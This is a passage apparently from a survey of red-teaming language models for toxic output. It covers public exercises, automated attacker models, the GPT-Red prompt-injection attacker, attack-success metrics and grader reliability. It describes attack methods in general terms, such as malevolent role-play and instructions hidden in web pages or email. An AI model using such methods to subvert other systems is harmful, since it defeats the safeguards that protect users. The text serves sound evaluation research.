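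The reviewers also gave each conversation up to two topic labels. The most common label was discrimination and injustice, followed by hate speech and offensive language. Bullying and harassment was also in the top five, while sexual exploitation was among the less common labels, so the collection contains many more attempts to get toxic output than attempts to get sexual content involving exploitation. The labels describe what attackers attempted, and attempts to get offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on violence.

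The crowdworkers also missed an important kind of failure. Anthropic's own staff found that the reinforcement-learning model would write offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, such as a 4chan user. Ganguli and colleagues report that the dataset they released, which contains tens of thousands of attempts, has no successful attacks of this type.

### Public exercises

Some organisers have opened red-teaming to the public. The table shows how many suspected failures testers submitted in two such exercises and how many the graders accepted.

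| Exercise | Testers | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 42% |
| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

At the 2023 DEF CON conference, each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The organisers' first figures, in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show 17,469 conversations across 21 challenges. Only a few challenges concerned toxic output, and none asked for sexual content. In 773 conversations, people tried to make a model assert that some group was less valuable than others, and in 720 they tried to get a false statement based on a stereotype. Far more conversations, 2,350, were attempts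 to extract a hidden credit card number.

Skill mattered here too, as graders accepted 21 of the winner's 24 submissions, about twice the average rate. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the final report, which found that requests for role-play or a story worked well. When users sent aggressive messages, the models mostly replied with similar harmfulness and occasionally calmed things down. The exercise could not fairly rank the developers, because some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

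IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise focused on cultural stereotypes. IMDA, a government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited experts in languages, sociology and culture from nine Asian countries, then held a larger online round. Testers tried four models in English and in regional languages. They had to act like ordinary users and send at most three messages per attempt, and they earned more points for succeeding with fewer messages.

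Local knowledge helped testers recognise failures that outsiders would miss. In one case, a tester gave a model a false and demeaning explanation of a Thai idiom, and the model repeated it as the idiom's meaning.

The study's design can't support IMDA's conclusion that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use, because the testers were looking for bias and earned points for finding it. In one recommended prompt, the user already requests help with discrimination by asking how to tell the boss that a new coworker may not be worth keeping because she might soon be pregnant. The percentages are also shares of the replies that testers flagged, so they leave out the harmless replies that nobody flagged. Likewise, 86% of the accepted failures took only one message, but the scoring rewarded single-message failures.

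Graders accepted 67% of submissions in regional languages and 49% of those in English. The models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, as IMDA suggests. But some of the gap may come from differences between graders, because in the in-person round, staff linked to IMDA judged the English replies and a local annotator from each country judged the rest.

Some failures also take more than one reply to establish. A tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes. Assigning those three names at random would produce this arrangement one time in six. To show a bias, the tester would have to run the same request many times and count how often the names match the stereotypes.

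Neither exercise set out to find explicit output. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next round in Singapore, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tested for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes.

### How instructions change the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of instructions matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions or conditions differed. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

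They then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite them. Each new version named one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy) and described it broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. A model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried every attack on five open models, making 22,500 attempts. They kept the attacking model, its method and the grader the same throughout. The table gives the attack success rate for the 20,812 attempts with usable results.

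| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm described more narrowly | 16.1% |
| Harm described very specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The researchers directly controlled how specifically the instructions described the harm, so the evidence is strongest for this factor. Its overall effect was small, and the direction depended on the type of harm. As the description became more specific, the success rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% to 12.5%, while the rate for psychological harm fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

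The gap between instructions with and without examples is larger but harder to interpret, because the rewriting kept each original's examples and definitions. The comparison is therefore between a handful of documents that also differ in other ways. Examples may give an attacker something to copy, and definitions may make the attacking model more cautious or its requests easier to recognise.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the kind of harm and the choice of model each affect an attack's chance of success. Changing the kind of harm typically multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%. A difference of that size between two reports is not enough to conclude that one model is safer, because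 the teams may have looked for different kinds of harm.

The patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. But all the attackers were models, and none of the three subjects was hateful or sexual text as such, so the exact percentages may not apply to a human team looking for slurs. A bored crowdworker might copy an example even more closely than a model does, or ignore the instructions.

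Organisers should publish the instructions they gave testers along with their results. If the instructions never mentioned sexual content, for example, finding few sexual failures shows very little about the model.

### Red-teaming as reassurance

Feffer and colleagues warned in a 2024 survey that red-teaming can become "security theater", a display of precautions that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. All six exercises they examined found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half led to published examples of the failures. Developers often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether the problems were gone.

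"Red-teaming" is a vague term. A company can use it to describe a few days of open-ended experimentation or six months of work by hired specialists. Team members may also lack the independence or the power to act on what they find. An internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking its employer's product, while outsiders can recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that the team considers unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. The team also worries that the first kind takes attention away from the second. This concern is a good reason to define toxic failures before testing, but it doesn't justify ignoring them, because people disagree far less about racial abuse aimed at a user than about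 a rude joke.

In every case in the same survey, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is the best reply to the charge that red-teaming is theatre. Releasing a model after finding faults is also reasonable if the developer has fixed them, though outsiders need evidence of the fixes. Feffer and colleagues propose questions whose answers would supply much of that evidence. Before the exercise, the organisers would state which version of the model they are testing, which risk they are looking for and what would count as success. Afterwards, they would report the costs, the proposed fixes, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that they work.

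Some later exercises have been more demanding. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer describes how participants at DEF CON in 2024 had to find flaws that the model's published documentation did not cover. The organisers wanted major flaws rather than one-off tricks. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

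*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes using public exercises not only for evaluation but also to teach people how these systems fail and to bring communities' concerns into the process. An exercise can achieve those goals and still be poor evidence that a product is safe. The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is fair when a developer treats simply having done it as proof of safety, but much weaker when the developer publishes what the testers did, what they found and what changed.

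### The burden on testers

Red-teamers have to repeatedly read the text they provoke and record how harmful it is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators and emergency responders, whose work can cause lasting psychological symptoms, but notes that few studies have examined red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that, unlike moderators, who read what other people wrote, red-teamers help to create the abuse, often by playing a character. Many red-teamers are not full-time employees of the company whose model they test, so they may lack benefits that would make mental healthcare affordable.

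*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found effects that lasted long after exposure, including poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (the distress of acting against one's own values or witnessing others do so). People who were better at getting harmful output could feel worse about having produced it. One participant could no longer watch or listen to stories involving severe violence or crimes against children. These accounts show that the harm can be serious, but not how many red-teamers experience it.

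Ganguli and colleagues took precautions after consulting people who protect workers from harmful content. They warned workers clearly about what they might see, let them avoid any topic, and encouraged them to take breaks and switch between this and other tasks. They treated reviewing as riskier because reviewers read conversations they had not written. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour rather than a fee per task, and shared a chat channel with the researchers.

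In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging, but the survey was optional, and reviewers who disliked the work may have been less likely to respond. It also asked only about the tasks people had just finished, so it could have missed effects that appeared later. There was no comparison group without the precautions, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

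Careful grading can conflict with protecting the people who do it. *STAR* assigned attacks on a group to graders from that group, who may recognise abuse that others miss. But these graders then have to read abuse aimed at their own group, so organisers should make it especially easy for them to skip a conversation or stop.

Models can write the attacks instead of people, but someone still has to check the output. The researchers who studied the wording of instructions report that their review exposed them to stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

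### What a red team's results can establish

A single confirmed conversation is enough to prove that a given version of a system can write a certain kind of abuse. A large and varied collection of conversations also shows what kinds of failure exist and which approaches lead to them, though the list will never be complete. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers had 20 labels available and still often had to choose "Other". If organisers assign testers to models at random, as Anthropic did, the results can also show which model better resists that team.

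Red-teaming exercises cannot show how common failures are in ordinary use, because participants are trying to make the model fail. At DEF CON, where every participant worked on a task from the organisers' list, the 2,702 accepted failures made up 42% of submissions and 15% of conversations. They made up only about 3% of the models' replies, if models wrote half of the 164,208 messages and each accepted conversation contained one failure.

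Red-teaming that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret. If a random sample of 1,000 ordinary replies contains no failures, and the grader misses none, the true failure rate in that traffic is probably below 0.3%. A thousand unsuccessful attacks don't support a similar estimate, because they aren't a random sample of what users ask, and the next attacker may try something new.

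## Red-teaming with other models

Anthropic's crowdworkers took several months to make 38,961 attacks. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of test questions and use the replies to write more effective ones.

One model, the attacker, writes a question, and the model under test, the target, replies. A classifier scores how offensive the reply is. The attacker learns from the scores to write more questions like those that worked, and the process repeats. The attacker needs only the target's replies, so outsiders can also test a commercial chatbot this way, within the company's limits on use. Any mistakes the classifier makes affect the whole search, because the attacker pursues whatever the classifier marks as a failure.

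### Half a million questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) established the method. The target was DeepMind's Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, given a hand-written introduction that set it up as a chatbot. Because it had no post-training, its failure rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. Gopher was also the attacker, and the classifier was a smaller version of Gopher trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots.

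The researchers generated questions in four ways. In the simplest, zero-shot generation, they asked the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone. This produced 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. In few-shot generation, they added five of these questions to the attacker's instructions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they trained the attacker further on the questions that had drawn such replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for offensive replies and penalise it for straying too far from its original way of writing, trying three strengths of penalty.

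| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
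| Paid workers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The last column measures variety, which fell as the attacker became more successful. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these were variations on what someone would do if nobody could see them. Counting such similar successes separately overstates how many different failures the attacker found.

A smaller attacker model, with seven billion parameters, became more successful without losing variety, but partly because it generated more questions that were themselves offensive. As its examples favoured successful questions more strongly, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, and the share of its questions that were offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. Offensive questions are less useful for finding out what happens to polite users.

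The zero-shot questions were better for that purpose. More than four-fifths of the offensive replies they drew were answers to inoffensive questions, compared with about a quarter for the paid workers' questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who wrote their questions for other chatbots. The test also used only their opening questions, so they could not adapt to the replies.

There were enough failures for the researchers to look for causes by sorting the 18,444 questions into 100 groups by wording. They found that the chatbot tended to go along with questions that assumed it would do something wrong. It also gave vulgar or sexual answers to questions about embarrassing moments. One offensive joke that it repeated appeared 546 times in its training data, where a developer could find and delete it.

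Automation also makes it practical to look for patterns that appear only across many replies. Perez and colleagues had the attacker write names of groups and question templates, then put each group into the same questions and compared how often the replies were offensive. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attributed to its introduction. Someone still has to check the attacker's list of groups, because it included gnomes, which are not a real group of people.

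The team also had the attacker hold 4,000 conversations for each method, with up to eight messages per side. When the attacker was trying to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been. This fits the idea that a model continues the tone of a conversation, but some conversations may have had a nastier subject from the start.

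### Establishing what counts as harmful

The loop requires the tester to already have a classifier for the harm. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that starting with a classifier skips much of the work. Before release, a developer may not know what kinds of bad output a model will produce, and a ready-made classifier may have been trained on text unlike the model's output. What counts as harmful also depends on where people will use the model.

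Casper and colleagues add that red-teaming has limited value if a good classifier already exists, because the developer could use the classifier to filter the model's output. This goes too far, because a filter may reject every reply the model generates, as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They consider it better to find the failures before release and train the model to avoid them. The argument about unknown harms is stronger, because neither a filter nor an attacker can look for a harm that nobody has defined.

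Casper and colleagues therefore start by exploring what the model writes. They sampled 80,000 sentences from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, sorted them into 100 clusters using the model's internal activity, and took 200 from each to get 20,000 varied sentences. Next, the tester has people label such a sample and trains a classifier on the labels to measure harm. Finally, an attacker uses that classifier as a guide to exploit the model's weaknesses.

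To measure toxicity precisely, the researchers used an existing classifier instead of human judges. The classifier marked less than 1% of the original sample as toxic, but 31% of the completions when the trained attacker supplied the prompts. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the prompts.

That experiment shows that the steps work together, but it could not test whether human judgement improves on a ready-made definition. An experiment on false statements gives some indication. People and ChatGPT each labelled 20,000 statements as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither, and agreed on only 54%. An attacker trained with one set of labels would therefore often earn rewards for statements that were acceptable under the other.

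Most automated methods still depend on ready-made safety classifiers, according to Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). These classifiers cover toxicity but may miss politely worded racism. An attacker gets no reward for provoking the racism they miss, so it will not learn to look for it. Padmakumar and colleagues propose a way to train an attacker that can pursue any goal a tester gives it, including goals absent from its training.

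### Why attackers repeat themselves

In reinforcement learning, the attacker adjusts its writing to make the average value of this quantity as large as possible:

*R* − β*D*

*R* is the classifier's score for the target's reply. *D* measures how far the attacker's writing has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for this, which keeps the questions readable. The formula doesn't reward a new failure more than an old one. Suppose the attacker has found a question that works 40% of the time, while untried questions work 4% of the time on average. Asking the old question again brings about ten times as much reward as trying a new one, so the attacker repeats it.

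A larger β preserves variety, but it also holds the attacker close to a model that may be poor at attacking. Hong and colleagues instead add rewards for randomness and novelty:

*R* − β*D* − λ log π + λ₁*B*₁ + λ₂*B*₂

Here π is the probability the attacker assigned to its question, so less likely questions get a higher reward. *B*₁ is larger when the question's wording differs from that of all the attacker's earlier questions, and *B*₂ is larger when its meaning differs. The λs set the weight of each bonus. A question becomes less novel each time the attacker repeats it. Randomness alone adds little variety, because an attacker can choose at random from a handful of very different questions and never try anything else.

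Against a small GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, the curious attacker provoked about as many toxic replies as other trained attackers, with much more variety. Against models trained to follow instructions, it provoked more toxic replies than the others and again showed more variety. It also provoked toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that had been extensively trained to avoid them. The gain in variety is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured variety in much the same way as they rewarded it. The gain in success is more persuasive, since the extra rewards could easily have made the attacker worse at provoking toxic replies.

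Without a reward for variety, an attacker can even get stuck on prompts that don't work. When Casper and colleagues removed this reward, their attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, have one model propose many different goals and a trained attacker pursue each one. In OpenAI's example, the goal is to test whether ChatGPT will give illicit advice. One model lists kinds of advice, such as how to steal a car, and the attacker earns rewards for getting the advice it was assigned. A tester looking for toxic output could assign a different targeted group or type of abuse each time, as *STAR* did with human testers.

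### GPT-Red and attempt budgets

By 2026, developers were training attackers on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions that conflict with those it should follow, for example by hiding them in a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

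OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and still completing their tasks. This setup discourages GPT-Red from repeating itself, because an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders have learned to resist it.

In a test, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate mostly shows that the model learned to resist this particular attacker, and a different one might succeed more often.

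OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra deals with this problem by using some attackers that played no part in the model's training. They talk with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI reports the results by attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets. With a budget of 15, the model passes only if it resists all 15 attempts. This is a sensible way to test against determined attackers, who can keep trying after a refusal, but the failure rate then depends on the budget.

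Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used a similar measure for prompt injections hidden in outside content. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

These results are of little use for judging how often models produce hateful or sexual output. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra covers only biology, violence and cybersecurity. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. The multi-turn test measures whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm, but a racist tirade may hurt its readers without giving anyone such help. Training against jailbreaks may well make it harder to get abusive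 output from a model too, but the published jailbreak scores don't show how much harder. The Challenging Prompts do include hate and sexual content, but they are fixed conversations, so no attacker adapts to the model's replies.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in the two models it released that November and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

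### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate depends on which prompts the attacker chooses as well as on how the target responds to them. For single attempts, it is

Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the share of the attacker's attempts that use prompt *x*, *f*(*x*) is the chance that the target's reply to that prompt counts as a failure, and Σ means adding up over all prompts. A stronger attacker changes *q* and leaves *f* alone. Suppose a chatbot gives abusive replies half the time to one question in 1,000, and never to the rest. An attacker that picks questions at random will succeed 0.05% of the time. One that has learned which questions work will succeed 50% of the time, although the chatbot is exactly the same.

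In the study by Perez and colleagues, the attacker's success rate against the same chatbot ranged from 3.7% to 42.3%, depending on how it wrote its questions. If a developer reports a higher rate for this year's model than for last year's, the model may be worse, or the attacker may have improved. To tell which, the developer has to run the same attacker against both models, with the same grader and budget. Even then, the comparison favours a model that was trained against that attacker, because the training lowered *f* on the prompts the attacker tends to use.

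A low rate of toxic output may only mean that the attacker is weak. Casper and colleagues' repetitive attacker succeeded 0% of the time, while their better attacker succeeded 31% of the time against the same model. Perez and colleagues treat a run that finds no failures as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of questions it included.

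## Deciding whether a reply is a failure

A failure rate depends on the grader that decides which replies count as failures. The grader can be a person, a classifier trained to recognise toxic text, or a language model with written instructions. Every grader misses some failures and flags some acceptable replies. Its detection rate is the share of failures it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies it flags. In ordinary use, acceptable replies vastly outnumber failures, so even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

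### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It was free and fast, and it became the usual tool for measuring online abuse, handling 500 million requests a day at its peak. Besides toxicity, it scores text for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit content, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*.

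*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and found that researchers often drew conclusions its scores couldn't support. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. But the instructions for the people who labelled the training data let them mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

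Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, so the score is a probability only when toxic text is that common, which is unusual. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only one text in 100 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A cut-off that works well on a balanced test set can therefore flag more harmless texts than toxic ones in ordinary use.

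Perspective API also scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. The GPT-3.5-Turbo completions that Jain and colleagues scored averaged 524 characters, so the ends of many of them may not have been scored. On its Conversation AI project page, Jigsaw advised against using the tool for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

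Jigsaw retrained the models behind its Perspective API without announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. The most toxic of the dataset's four bands contained 5,228 full sentences, down from about 25,000 in 2020.

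The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 models by the share of their output that was toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old output, 24 models changed places, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of a detoxification method published only months earlier fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new model could look safer than an old one just because it was scored later. Readers can still compare Gehman and colleagues' 2020 figures with each other, but not with scores from later years.

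Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' output and rescore all of it together before comparing models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to move to another tool. After that, researchers won't be able to use it to rescore old output or score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare a new classifier with Perspective API.

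The replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Testers can keep a fixed copy of Llama Guard or a similar open model, but these models follow a written policy that the tester supplies, so testers have to publish the policy with their results.

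### People

People can recognise sarcasm, quotation and context that a classifier misses, but they often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of comments. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

Some of this disagreement follows from people's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words but insulted no group. The participants also answered questions about their politics and their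 attitudes to race, free speech and tradition.

Beliefs mattered most for the prejudiced posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Those who thought hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Race mattered less. On a five-point scale, the average offensiveness rating was 3.85 among Black participants and 3.59 among white participants. Ratings of swearing correlated most strongly with traditional values, but at only 0.25.

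The findings on dialect are less clear. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist. Black and white participants did not differ in their ratings in either study. Recruiting graders of several races is therefore not enough to balance a panel, because people of the same race can hold very different beliefs.

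Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions, whereas a developer's graders usually apply a written rule. A detailed rule probably reduces disagreement, but whoever writes it decides the hard cases for everyone. Graders still have to interpret the rule. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues gave people instructions adapted from Jigsaw's. Agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, similar to the agreement among Anthropic's reviewers.

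People agree much more about whether a model did what the user asked than about whether its reply is abusive. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies to harmful requests as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, and agreed on all of them. They had practised with their categories, so other graders might agree slightly less often. But this difference suggests that abuse is hard to grade mainly because people disagree about what is abusive, rather than because graders are careless.

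A majority vote hides this disagreement. If two of five graders find a reply abusive, it counts as acceptable, even if those two belong to the group the reply describes. Testers should record the individual votes, so that readers can see how the failure rate changes when one, three or all five graders must find a reply abusive for it to count as a failure.

### Language models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of replies in the time a person takes to grade a few. The tester gives the model the rule, the conversation and perhaps some examples, and it returns a verdict or a score.

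Good models now agree closely with people on simple questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the same 100 replies, and its verdict on compliance matched the human one 95 times (kappa 0.86). It did less well on finer judgements about the 77 refusals. It agreed with people 91% of the time on whether a refusal condemned the request as wrong (kappa 0.79), and 81% of the time on whether a refusal suggested a morally better alternative (kappa 0.59). Deciding whether a joke demeans someone is probably more like these finer judgements than like spotting a refusal.

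A high agreement rate can be misleading when one answer is rare. GPT-5.5 agreed with people 96% of the time on whether a refusal began with an explanation, but the kappa was only 0.55, because few refusals began that way and the grader could usually be right by answering no. If one reply in 1,000 is toxic, a grader that never flags anything will agree with people 99.9% of the time.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader with a similar problem. The grader checked conversations with AI agents that handled transactions, and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The defects were unrelated to toxicity, but the case is a good reason to test a grader on known failures before trusting it when it reports none.

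Model graders also have biases that distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output. They also describe two automated graders that often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### What counts as a successful attack

Even a careful grader gives misleading results if it checks for the wrong thing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the classifier or model they used as the grader.

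To see how much this matters, the researchers ran eight graders from these papers on the same 1,040 replies. The replies came from an automated attack that tried to get two Llama models to comply with 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. For a single model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader. The table shows the mistakes four of the graders made, judged against that researcher's labels.

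| Grader | Successes caught, of 48 | Other replies flagged, of 992 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 4.5% |

GPT-4o agreed most closely with the human labels when it was given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, with a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI Moderation agreed least, at 0.21. The labels come from one person and are not definitive, but some of the graders' mistakes are obvious. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and it missed many replies to requests for misinformation, a category it does not cover.

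The choice of grader even reversed which model looked safer. Human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, a difference too small to mean anything. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which would make Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which would make Llama 2 look safer.

The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

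Graders can disagree about the same reply because some check whether the model complied and others check whether the reply could do harm. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for fake news. The model replies with an obviously silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that it isn't true. A grader that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, but a person may well decide that the headline could not deceive anyone.

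The two questions can also have different answers for toxic output. A user might ask for a vicious joke about Belgians and get a mild pun about chips. The model has complied, but the joke demeans nobody. Another model might refuse to write a racist essay and then add that the stereotype is basically true. A search for refusal phrases would count this reply as a refusal, although it is toxic. Mittal's first-stage grader treated any reply of fewer than 30 characters as a refusal, which would be a poor rule for toxicity because an insult can be a single word.

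Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies also differ in how many replies they collect per request. In one comparison, an older attack that got one reply per request succeeded on 31% of requests, while a new attack that got 392 succeeded on 89%. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the final grade. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of failure per reply makes at least one failure almost certain.

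The researchers then repeated an experiment on Llama 2 that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. The original study had reported a success rate of 31% for the plain prompts, with one reply to each, and 88% for its best attack. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the rate for the plain prompts to 83% by asking for 50 replies to each and making the model choose its words more randomly. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent strength of some attacks may come from repeated tries.

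Many of the 160 prompts weren't harmful either. The adult content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. A model can answer both without writing anything explicit or breaking a reasonable rule. Success rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including this one, mostly because the models had answered ordinary questions. Anyone comparing two attack success rates should therefore look at the definition of success and at a sample of the prompts and of the replies counted as successes.

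### Dialect and identity

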